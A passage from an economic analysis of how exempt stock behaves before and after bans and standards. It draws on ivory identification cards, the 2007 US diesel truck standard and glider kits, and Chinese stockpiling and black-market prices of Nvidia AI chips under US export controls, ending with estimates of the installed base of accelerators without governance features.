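Dating a tusk takes a laboratory, and shops and police rely on documents instead. From 2004 China required licensed sellers to give each ivory item an identification card, with a small photograph for larger pieces. Buyers didn't always take the card, and Stiles explains that a shop could then attach it to another carving without anyone being able to tell whether that one came from legal ivory. The journalist Bryan Christy, whom Hsiang and Sekar quote, reported that the cards had become valuable and dealers traded them.

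Unlike a machine gun's registration, an ivory card could be reused. If buyers left the card behind, a seller could use it to pass off one illegal carving after another as legal, so the exempt stock appeared never to run down. Zhao and colleagues found that 16 of the 60 licensed shops still trading in spring 2017 didn't display the right cards with their ivory.

A complete ban removes this cover because it makes all elephant ivory in shop windows illegal. But Xiao found that many sellers of old pieces believed, or claimed to believe, that the ban applied only to new ivory. About 24 percent of the illegal items in the 2018 survey were old stock. Some shops also mixed elephant ivory into displays of mammoth ivory, which still needs no card.

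### Whether the 2008 sale raised poaching

Supporters of the approved sales hoped that legal ivory would lower the price and take business away from poachers. Hsiang and Sekar argue that the 2008 sale instead increased poaching, because legal ivory gave smugglers cover and may have made buyers feel that ivory was acceptable again.

Their evidence comes from a CITES program in which field workers count elephant carcasses at dozens of sites in Africa and Asia and judge how each animal died. The share of dead elephants that poachers had killed averaged 0.34 from 2003 to 2007, then jumped by 0.13 in 2008. For every 100 elephants that died in other ways, poachers killed about 52 before the jump and about 89 after it, an increase of 72 percent. Hsiang and Sekar adjust this to 66 percent because slightly fewer elephants died of other causes in 2008.

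CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) rejected the finding. Its advisers said poaching had climbed gradually from 2006 to 2011, and that the jump appeared only because Hsiang and Sekar gave a site with two carcasses as much weight as one with a hundred. The financial crisis and other events of 2008 could also have affected poaching.

Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, found the jump only at small sites. Seven large sites accounted for just over half of the poached elephants in the data. Changing the recorded cause of death for seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008, all at the smallest sites, made the jump statistically insignificant. They also saw no marked change in raw ivory prices in Africa or China that year.

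Hsiang and Sekar answered most of these points. In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), they noted that shipping costs, which the advisers had blamed, fell in 2009 rather than 2008, and that Chinese sales of gold and diamonds showed no similar jump. In a later revision of their paper, they weighted each site by its average number of carcasses and got almost the same jump, 0.128. They also argue that prices can't settle the matter, because easier smuggling lowers the black-market price and stronger demand raises it, so poaching can increase while the price stays flat.

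The estimate is still fragile. It shrinks to about 0.10 when Hsiang and Sekar include data from 2002, the program's first and least reliable year, and it loses statistical significance when they use only the few years around the sale. The timing is also a problem, because CITES approved China as a buyer in July 2008 but the ivory didn't arrive until the spring of 2009, so in 2008 poachers and smugglers could have responded only to the news. Monthly data might show whether poaching increased after July. Hsiang and Sekar asked CITES for it, but the data was private under agreements with the countries that collect it.

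Both sides accept that poaching rose in the years around the sale. No one has proven that the sale caused a sudden jump, but neither side found the lasting decline that the sale's supporters had hoped for.

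## Trucks, where exempt equipment was bought early and kept longer

A truck, unlike a stored tusk, earns money as it wears out, and it competes with new models that must meet a standard. An accelerator made before a law requires governance features would be in a similar position, though it would probably go out of date faster.

The best-studied case is the US diesel-engine standard of 2007. EPA adopted it in 2001, which gave truck buyers about six years' notice. It cut the soot a heavy engine could emit by 90 percent and, in stages up to 2010, cut the nitrogen oxides by more than 90 percent.

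### Why stricter standards keep old vehicles running

The economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out in 1982 what happens to old cars when only new ones have to meet a stricter standard. New cars become more expensive, so some buyers choose used ones instead, and used cars rise in price. An owner whose old car breaks down then has more reason to repair it. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, a review of rules that treat old and new equipment differently, gives Gruenspecht's condition for scrapping a car. In words, the owner scraps it if:

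value in working order − scrap value < cost of repair

Suppose an old car needs a $1,600 repair. It would sell for $2,000 in working order and $500 as scrap, so the repair adds only $1,500 to its price and the owner scraps it. If a new standard raises the price of working cars like his by $200, the repair adds $1,700 and the owner repairs the car.

Gruenspecht applied this to the 1981 US car standards and calculated that they would cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions from all cars would rise by about 1 percent over the first four years, and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2 percent, because people would keep older, dirtier cars. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5 percent lower than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent lower. Most of these figures are forecasts, since he published in 1982.

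*Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) estimated that when a used vehicle's value rises by 1 percent, owners scrap about 0.7 percent fewer of them. In the paper's model of fuel-economy standards, 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings disappear because old vehicles stay in use.

Power plants last much longer than cars, so their owners can delay replacing them for longer. One study that Stavins reviews found that environmental rules raised the age of US power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. Another found that utilities ran old coal plants harder than new ones, because the new ones had to operate expensive equipment to remove sulfur. Accelerators are short-lived, so by the same reasoning their owners probably can't put off replacement for long.

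Stavins also explains why governments rarely withdraw such exemptions. Existing owners know what they would lose and can organize to keep it, which is harder for people who don't yet know they will buy new equipment in ten years. In the 1960s, for example, California car owners organized and defeated a plan to make them retrofit their cars.

### How much the exemption can be worth

A carrier buys a new truck only if it expects the truck's profits to cover the price. If a standard makes new trucks more expensive, freight rates must eventually rise until buying one pays again. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, derive how much more a truck must earn each year for every extra dollar on its price:

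r ÷ (1 − e^(−rT))

Here r is the interest rate and T is the truck's life in years. If a standard adds $10,000 to the price of a truck that lasts ten years, and interest is 12 percent, a new truck must earn about $1,720 more a year.

A used truck without the new equipment earns the same higher freight rates. If it has five years left, the extra earnings are worth about $6,460 today, discounted the same way as for the exempt leaf blower. Its price can rise by roughly that much at most, plus a small gain if the owner runs it a little longer. This limit is 65 percent of the added cost, rather than half, because earnings over the next five years are worth more today than earnings over the five years after that. A year later, the limit is about $5,460. If the old truck covers only two-thirds as many miles as a new one, the limit starts at about $4,300.

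Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 for the 2007 engines. EPA projected only $3,230, which would limit the gain on the five-year-old truck to about $2,090. EPA also expected the new trucks to cost $4,600 more to operate over their lives, which would make an exempt truck somewhat more valuable.

A new truck's fuel savings can outweigh the benefit of buying an exempt one. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite an industry survey in which fuel made up 38 percent of a truck's costs and purchase or lease payments only 10 percent. If a truck costs $100,000, a $10,000 surcharge therefore raises total costs by about 1 percent. A new model that burns 3 percent less fuel saves slightly more than that, so the exempt truck has no cost advantage. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins expected no early buying before the US greenhouse-gas standards for 2019 to 2027, because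 EPA projected that fuel savings would repay the added cost within several years.

The diesel standards of 2002 to 2010 made exempt trucks more attractive by raising the operating costs of new ones. NADA, the US car and truck dealers' association, reports that the new engines needed more maintenance, broke down more often and used more fuel. Dealers have an interest in looser standards, but EPA had also expected higher operating costs. However, an old truck's repair bills grow every year. In the $10,000 example, an extra $1,720 a year in repairs and lost working days would cancel the benefit of the exemption.

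### The rush before the 2007 standard

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins looked for early buying in monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, from 1991 to 2015. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month. Their regression was:

sales = constant + a × GDP + b × oil price + year + month of year + unexplained part

They then compared the unexplained part of sales before and after July 2007, which they took as the date of the standard. Monthly sales were 4,000 to 4,500 higher than the regression predicted in the seven months before that date, and 4,700 to 5,200 lower in the seven months after. The difference in size between the rise and the fall is not statistically significant, which fits with buyers only having bought earlier than they otherwise would have.

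Each total in the table is a monthly estimate multiplied by the number of months the researchers count. The monthly estimates look fairly stable, but the totals depend a lot on the number of months.

| Months counted on each side | Extra trucks before | Missing trucks after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,800 | 27,100 |
| 5 | 11,200 | 47,500 |
| 6 | 44,300 | 24,000 |
| 7 | 31,400 | 36,500 |
| 8 | 32,700 | 39,400 |

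Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins blame the odd results for five and six months on oil, whose price rose 66 percent in 2007.

The date is a bigger problem, because FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) put the changeover to the new engines in January 2007, not July. If that is right, six of the seven "before" months came after the changeover. Dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines (Smith and Lockridge, *2007 Truck Market*, 2007), so part of the spike may be dealers selling that stock in early 2007.

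The regression also can't measure a boom that filled most of 2006, because it estimates a separate sales level for each year and the 2006 level absorbs the boom. Within 2007, the unexplained sales must add up to zero, so a strong first half guarantees a weak second half, whatever the cause. This makes the close match between spike and slump weaker evidence than it seems.

Industry estimates are larger. In March 2007, Smith and Lockridge reported that analysts put the early purchases at around 55,000 trucks, nearly four months of average sales. NADA cites a survey by the consulting firm NERA that counted 104,077 extra trucks from 2005 on, about seven months of sales. By comparison, the surplus of assault weapons in 1994 was a little more than a year's normal output.

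Some researchers doubt that early buying happened at all. ERM (2022), an environmental research group, compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks and found no evidence that a rush and slump affected manufacturing jobs around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. Kenny Vieth of the forecasting firm ACT Research dismissed the report's claim of no early buying as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected light vehicles as a comparison because oil prices and the economy affect them differently from heavy vehicles. Reports written at the time make the rush of 2006 hard to doubt, but its size is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

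Evidence for the other standards is mixed. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that heavy-truck production in the US and Canada rose 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the 2002 deadline. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no effect in 1998, 2002 or 2010 as strong as the one in 2007. They suggest that the 2007 standard had a stronger effect because it cost the most and required unfamiliar technology that many carriers feared would be unreliable. If so, some carriers bought early to avoid being the first to try the new engines, as well as to save money.

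### What early buying does to used trucks

Gruenspecht argued that a standard raises the value of used vehicles, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins show that early buying can lower it first. Carriers that expect higher freight rates after the cut-off date buy extra trucks before it. The extra trucks compete for the same freight, so rates fall, used trucks lose value and owners retire the oldest ones early. After the cut-off, carriers buy few new trucks, the fleet shrinks as old ones wear out, and rates climb above their original level.

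Carriers buy early until the losses they expect in the first stage equal the gains they expect in the second. A truck bought just before the cut-off therefore earns no more than a normal return, even though it is exempt. In the earlier example of a good that factories could make without limit for $4, notice of a ban also led to a stockpile instead of a jump in price. Most of the stockpiled trucks, however, were in use hauling freight.

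Used-truck prices should therefore have dipped before 2007 and recovered later, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins tested only the prediction about sales. Used-truck prices over time wouldn't be enough to show whether this happened, because the recession that began in December 2007 reduced demand for trucks of every age. A better test would compare the prices of trucks with 2006 and 2007 engines in the same month and at the same mileage, adjusting for age.

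The evidence on scrapping is also indirect. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared EPA's assumptions for the 2007 standard with what happened by 2022, and found that EPA had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. Slow scrapping may account for some of the underestimate, but the comparison also covered sales, mileage and emissions per engine.

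### Glider kits

Some truck owners extended the exemption beyond the life of the original truck by buying a glider kit, which is a new cab and frame sold without an engine. A workshop installs a rebuilt engine from an older truck, and often a used transmission and rear axle. Mechanics had long used these kits to save good engines from wrecked trucks. After 2007, the kits also let buyers avoid the new exhaust equipment, because a rebuilt engine from around 2000 didn't need it.

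The exemption came with the engine, much as a machine gun's exemption comes with its registered auto sear, and a new cab made the old engine more useful. Each glider needed an existing engine, so the kits couldn't increase the number of old engines, but they kept some in service that would otherwise have been scrapped. EPA estimated that glider sales grew from under 1,000 a year before 2010 to about 10,000 in 2015.

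EPA closed most of this route in a 2016 rule. From 2018, a glider's engine generally had to meet the standards for the year the workshop assembled the truck, although small builders could still make up to 300 a year with older engines. In 2017, under a new administration, EPA proposed repealing the limits. In July 2018 it promised to temporarily stop enforcing the cap, but withdrew the promise within three weeks, after opponents went to court.

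Owners of old power plants extended their exemption in a similar way. A plant lost the exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions, but routine maintenance didn't count. Stavins describes enforcement actions from 1999 alleging that utilities had passed off major upgrades and life-extension projects as routine maintenance.

### The 2027 standard

The next big change was due with 2027 engines. EPA's 2023 version of the rule tightened the limit on nitrogen oxides again and made manufacturers responsible for emissions equipment for much longer. It would extend the warranty from 100,000 to 450,000 miles, and the distance over which an engine had to stay within the limits from 435,000 to 650,000 miles. Manufacturers said these two requirements added more than $20,000 to the cost of a truck, according to Truck Parts & Service's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good,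 scale back warranty requirements*. Buyers would benefit from the longer warranty, so the disadvantage of a new truck would be smaller than its extra cost.

Trucking associations asked for a delay until 2031, but EPA kept the 2027 date, as Overdrive's *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'* reports. In July 2026 EPA proposed keeping the old warranty periods and delaying the longer useful-life requirement until 2030. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) estimates savings of up to $6,000 per truck, while manufacturers thought the $20,000 might fall by half.

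By then many fleets had already bought early. A manager at Pilot, which runs truck stops and its own fleet, told Heavy Duty Trucking that it was unrealistic to hope the rule would disappear. By early September manufacturers had sold all their production slots for 2026 (Fisher 2026, *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*), so factory capacity limited how many trucks fleets could buy early.

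Orders then fell to about half their usual October level. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026), an ACT Research analyst said fleets wanted trucks but couldn't plan without knowing the rules and their costs. In November, orders jumped to 57,100, the highest monthly figure ACT Research has recorded, although the rival firm FTR counted 50,100. Lockridge (2026), in *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, attributes the jump to fleets that had given up waiting for the final rule.

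The November record probably doesn't reflect a rush to beat the cut-off date. The 2026 slots were already full, and some of the orders made up for a weak October. Orders averaged about 35,400 a month over October and November.

The cut-off may not end sales of current engines. EPA has proposed letting manufacturers sell some engines that miss the new limits if they pay a penalty. Cummins, a large engine maker, plans to keep offering its current engines while it phases in the new ones, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins Adjusts 2027 Engine Rollout After EPA Proposal* (2026). Fleets that hurried to order in the summer may still be able to buy much the same truck in 2027. The proposal could also make the exemption less valuable. In the earlier example, an added cost of $20,000 could raise the used truck's value by up to about $12,900. If that cost halves, as manufacturers predict, the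 maximum gain would halve too.

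## Stockpiling of AI chips before export controls

Chinese technology companies have had to guess when the United States would next restrict the chips they buy, whereas truck fleets knew the date of each new diesel standard years ahead. Several times since 2023, the companies have ordered far more chips than usual because they expected a new rule, and much of what they ordered never arrived.

These episodes show how buyers of AI hardware behave when they expect a shortage. They don't show whether anyone would pay more for a chip without governance features, because the rules limited which chips could go to which buyers. An accelerator that reached China before a cut-off date had the same functions as one that Nvidia could no longer send there.

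Press reports also tend to mix together pre-buying, the scarcity premium on units that were already in China when a rule took effect, and the price of smuggled units, which has to cover the smuggler's costs and risks as well.

### The controls since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and later the H800. A rule announced on October 17, 2023 covered those too, and Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and required a license for the H20 from April 2025. It also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS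 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Digital Today reported that by the spring of 2026 the United States had partly eased its controls, but China did not allow the imports. The remote-access rule of November 19, 2026 tightened the controls again. It also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for customers headquartered in the US.

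### Orders for the A800 and H800

In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Data Center Dynamics. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. The companies feared that Washington would soon ban the A800 too.

Some of this buying was ordinary business. Nvidia said that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-center equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nobody outside the four companies knows how much they would have ordered if they had not feared a ban.

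The October rule was due to take effect 30 days after its announcement. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. But on October 24 it disclosed that the government had made the rule effective immediately, according to Fortune (2023). The early cut-off left speculators almost no time to act. By then the orders for 2024 had passed $5 billion. If Nvidia delivered the planned $1 billion in 2023, the buyers got about a sixth of what they had ordered, plus whatever Nvidia managed to ship in the week between the announcement and the cut-off.

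The chips that had reached China did not become noticeably scarce. In 2024, Chinese data centers rented out a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Smuggling and earlier purchases apparently still covered demand two years after the first ban on the A100.

### The RTX 4090

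The same rule covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card, which can also run AI models. Its price in China rose within a day.

The RTX 4090's suggested retail price in China was about 13,000 yuan ($1,802). On October 18, merchants in a Shanghai electronics market charged up to 15,000 yuan, the South China Morning Post reported. A day later, vendors in Shenzhen were asking 20,000 yuan, 20 percent more than the day before (Zheng and Fan, 2023, *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar*). TechCentral found prices of up to 29,000 yuan on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and the South China Morning Post found some shops there asking 40,000 to 50,000. Several of Nvidia's main partners had withdrawn the card from their official online stores, so independent sellers set the prices.

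The highest prices probably didn't last. By October 23, Chinese media had concluded that shops could still sell the card to consumers, and DIGITIMES expected prices to return to normal after a short bout of hoarding, but they didn't return all the way. A later report, 3DTested's *AMD's RX 7900 XTX faces price hikes in China*, put the usual price at about $2,772, 54 percent above the suggested price and close to what the Shenzhen vendors had asked on October 19. Buyers were also switching to AMD's best gaming cards, a legal substitute. The price reports stop too soon to show when the premium ended.

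The price also rose in the United States, where the cheapest RTX 4090 on a large retail site went from $1,599 to $1,999, according to PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms*. The formula used for the leaf blowers therefore gives a Chinese premium of about 21 percent on October 19, although the Chinese price was 52 percent above the suggested one. But the US price had probably risen because traders were buying cards to send to China, so 21 percent understates the rule's effect.

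The evidence on volumes is poor. Custom PC's *Buy an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 now before new China ban* repeated a Twitter claim that Nvidia was rushing chips to card makers so they could build as many cards as possible before the deadline. PC Gamer described photographs of Vietnamese traders with piles of cards supposedly bound for China, but said it couldn't verify them.

### High-bandwidth memory in 2024

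High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. Huawei designs its own accelerators but needed foreign HBM to build them.

Huawei, Baidu and several startups began buying more HBM from Samsung in early 2024 because they expected the United States to restrict it, according to a Reuters report from that August in the Qatar Tribune. One of its three unnamed sources said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Most Chinese buyers wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best available, according to Asia Times. The restriction that came in December was the first to cover HBM exports to China as a whole, and Chinese firms had acquired "massive volumes" by then, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

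These buyers had most of a year to stock up, much longer than buyers of A800s had. Demand for AI chips was growing anyway, so the 30 percent can't all be pre-buying. The reports give no prices for memory already in China or for smuggled memory. Like refrigerant, HBM is useful only inside a machine, so a company could reasonably stockpile it for later production.

### The H20 and Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge

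The largest rush came in early 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of the year, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* puts Nvidia's sales to China and Hong Kong for the whole previous fiscal year at $17.1 billion.

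Other sources give lower figures. KrASIA cites a source who put the rush orders at more than $12 billion, of which Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth before April's license requirement. Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA’s H20* puts the orders at a million chips, or about $12,000 each. The buyers had wanted a year's supply but received only part of it, about 330,000 chips if "several billion" means $4 billion.

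An executive at a large Chinese technology company told KrASIA that the industry had widely expected the curb. But fear of a ban was not the buyers' only motive. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very popular AI model in January, and in February Tencent began building it into its main app, which greatly increased its need for computing power.

The license requirement left Nvidia with the chips it hadn't delivered. Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion of inventory, but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials and recorded a $4.5 billion charge, according to Fortune (2025). It also lost $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter and forecast that it would lose another $8 billion in the next. Supply chain experts told Fortune that Nvidia would probably scrap the chips. Customers elsewhere could buy better ones, and selling them the H20 might have reduced sales of those better chips.

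An H20's value therefore depended on which side of the Chinese border it was on when the rule came. Those already in Chinese data centers had become hard to replace, while identical chips in Nvidia's warehouses, just as old and scarce, were close to worthless. Nvidia had built up a stock for China that it could not sell anywhere else. This left it worse off than Hudson, which could still sell its R-22.

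None of these reports gives a resale price for H20s already in China, so the size of any premium is unknown. By September 2025, Chinese policy was also restricting demand. Fortune (2025) reported that China had banned purchases of Nvidia chips while domestic chips improved, and that the telecommunications company China Unicom would use Alibaba's AI chips in one of its data centers.

### Smuggled B300 servers in 2026

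A B300 server contains eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs. Nvidia can't lawfully sell it in China, so the servers there came through smugglers or intermediaries in third countries. Because there was never an exempt stock, the server's price in China has been a smuggling price from the start.

The table combines several press reports. Pan, Mo and Chen interviewed four anonymous industry sources for Reuters in April, and Benzinga gives the starting price from the same report. The June price is from Financial Times interviews with chip traders, summarized in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. The August price is from *B300半年涨三倍*, by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), and the September and October prices are from *倒卖B300* (2026), by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). The last two prices are from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas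 cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (Fang 方, 2026). The US price was about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April and October 2026, and the table uses $550,000 for every date in 2026.

| Date | Price in China | Multiple of the US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1.2 | Benzinga |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 1.8 | Pan and colleagues |
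| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | 2.0 | OODA Loop |
| Early August 2026 | Over 12 million yuan | 3.3 | Leiphone |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan | 4.1 | Caijing |
| October 10, 2026 | Over 17 million yuan | 4.6 | Caijing |
| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | Fang |

The multiples are rough. The Financial Times put the usual US price at only $400,000, which would raise the June multiple to 2.75.

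Reuters' sources blamed both a US crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. By August, according to Leiphone, one large company in eastern China was trying to buy possibly more than 10,000 of these servers and had told some suppliers not to sell to a rival.

A price that more than quadruples in ten months doesn't fit the holding condition if traders expected the rise, because they would have bought at 4 million yuan until the price jumped. Either news surprised them every month, or few of them could afford to buy. There is some evidence that few could afford it. A company employee told Caijing that the more regular channels sell at least 128 servers at a time, which cost more than a billion yuan at August prices for future delivery.

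Those prices for future delivery were far below the price of a server in stock. On September 8 a seller offered B300 servers in four to eight weeks for 10.3 million yuan each, while those in stock cost over 15 million. The gap probably reflects the risk that the server never arrives, since customs officers may seize it or the seller may sell it to someone else. Under the contract Caijing saw, a seller who did the latter owed the buyer 30 percent of the price. At a contract price of 10.3 million yuan, breaking the contract and paying the penalty was profitable once the market price exceeded about 13.4 million (1.3 × 10.3 million), which it already had. One middleman claimed that all the servers in stock came from broken contracts of this kind.

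Perhaps few of the advertised servers existed. The same middleman spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One evening he went to a hotel where a B300 owner was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 middlemen outside. Leiphone heard of at least three or four supposed sellers who had no servers and wanted confidential information about buyers' finances and computing plans. The table therefore mostly records asking prices. But reporters using different sources found the same steep rise, so it is fairly certain that prices went up.

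### The A100, five years old and rising

A100 servers in China are the closest example of a grandfathered accelerator selling at a premium. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the first controls in 2022. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the price of a used A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. B300 prices only doubled over roughly the same period.

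This happened more than three years after the ban, and after a period when A100s rented for less in China than in America. A premium set by the marginal buyer can appear late and suddenly. In 2026, a shortage of other chips triggered it. Smuggled servers were harder to get and Chinese customs was holding up chips that the US had approved, so buyers took what they could find. Fang describes the same pattern in December, when B300s had sold out and buyers were turning to H200s, H100s and A100s.

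Some of the A100s on sale had also come in illegally after 2022. A buyer who only wants computing power has no reason to pay more for one that arrived before the ban, so exempt and smuggled units probably sell for the same price.

Storing A100s would still have been a poor investment. The A800s that Chinese companies ordered in 2023 cost about $10,000 each, or $80,000 for eight. If the servers in the 2026 reports also hold eight chips, 600,000 yuan is about $88,000 for the whole machine. Someone who bought such a server in 2023 and stored it would have lost almost two-thirds of the purchase price by selling in late 2025. Selling in 2026, after one of the steepest price rises on record for old accelerators, would have roughly recovered the purchase price, with nothing to cover three years' interest.

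### What the remote-access rule did to prices

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't get a B300 could rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. Renting was a substitute for buying smuggled servers, so it helped limit their price. According to Downing, Nvidia began to restrict these rentals before the government did, by requiring its cloud partners to do at least 51 percent of their business with customers from outside China. The remote-access rule then restricted them further.

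Within days of the rule, owners outside China were offering to sell thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centers serving Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. One seller told a marketplace that the rule was why they were selling. Other Asian data centers looked for American tenants, and rents for B300s outside China fell, according to Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

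The owners sold because the rule has no exemption for chips already in use. A data center that misses the licensing deadline risks losing access to future exports, according to Morrison Foerster. As with ivory, a restriction that applied to existing stock gave owners a reason to get rid of it. But the chips remained useful to other customers, so their price outside China had much less room to fall than the price of ivory.

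The price of a B300 server in China rose from $2.8 million a week before the announcement to $3 million in early December. The loss of a substitute may explain the increase, but the price had already risen by about 10 percent in the month before, so it might have reached $3 million without the rule.

The premium on smuggled B300s has lasted about a year despite large-scale smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Domestic chips might end the premium. According to a Reuters report that Fang cites, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers. A change in US policy would end it sooner. President Trump has said that the US might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two to three years, once newer chips are out. Someone who paid $3 million for a server and then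 had to sell it at today's US price would lose more than 80 percent.

### Whether buyers stored the chips or used them

Most of the accelerators that reached China early seem to have gone into data centers. According to Fortune's *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities* (2025), the large Chinese companies had probably used their H20s to develop powerful AI. Buying a year's supply, as planned, would have left some H20s unused for months, but the companies received much less than that, and their need for computing was growing.

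Storing a server also means giving up rent. In April 2026 a B300 server could rent for up to 190,000 yuan a month, so an owner who kept one in a warehouse for a year would have lost up to 2.3 million yuan, about a third of the server's price. An owner who rented it out would still have gained from the price rise. People who buy trucks before a new standard have the same incentive, and they put the trucks to work immediately.

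Some of the early purchases may have created a reserve of chips that were installed but little used. Tom's Hardware mentions unused AI infrastructure in China at the time of the H20 rush, and the low rents of 2024 also suggest spare capacity.

Dealers keep servers in storage, but the known quantities are small. A middleman who visited three warehouses in Hong Kong in September 2026 told Caijing that he counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers, apparently on their way to buyers in mainland China. A bigger hoard could exist without outsiders knowing because, according to Pan and colleagues, many Chinese companies avoid putting Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions.

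## How many accelerators lack governance features, and how fast they lose value

Almost every accelerator in use today shipped without governance features. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 of the many millions of AI chips worldwide. If a law made these features standard, the price of older chips would depend on how long they remained a meaningful share of supply and how quickly they went out of date.

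### The installed base

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, therefore counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3, and an A100 as about 0.3. These ratios come from specification sheets, and real performance also depends on memory and networking.

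By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes time, about 16 million were running if the average lag between sale and use was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. That leaves 4 to 8 million sold but not yet running, enough that a hoard of a few hundred thousand chips would be hard to notice.

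The total tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were less than a year old. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales in 2026 follow that trend, they will add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to about 53 million, 2.7 times the year before. More than 60 percent of that total would be less than a year old. The projected growth is close to the latest yearly growth in capacity reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is 2.6 times.

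For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom. The database leaves out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though retirements make little difference while sales grow this fast.

The number of physical chips is less certain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips and 500,000 to 1 million older ones by the end of 2025, and that Huawei produced about 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025. Together, these roughly 4.5 million chips have the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s. The other 17.5 million H100-equivalents came mostly from Nvidia and Google. If the chips providing that power average between 0.8 and 1.5 H100-equivalents each, which is a guess, the world had 16 to 26 million AI chips at the end of 2025.

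Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the computing power at that date, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They use their chips or rent them out, so the stock available to buy is much smaller than the total.

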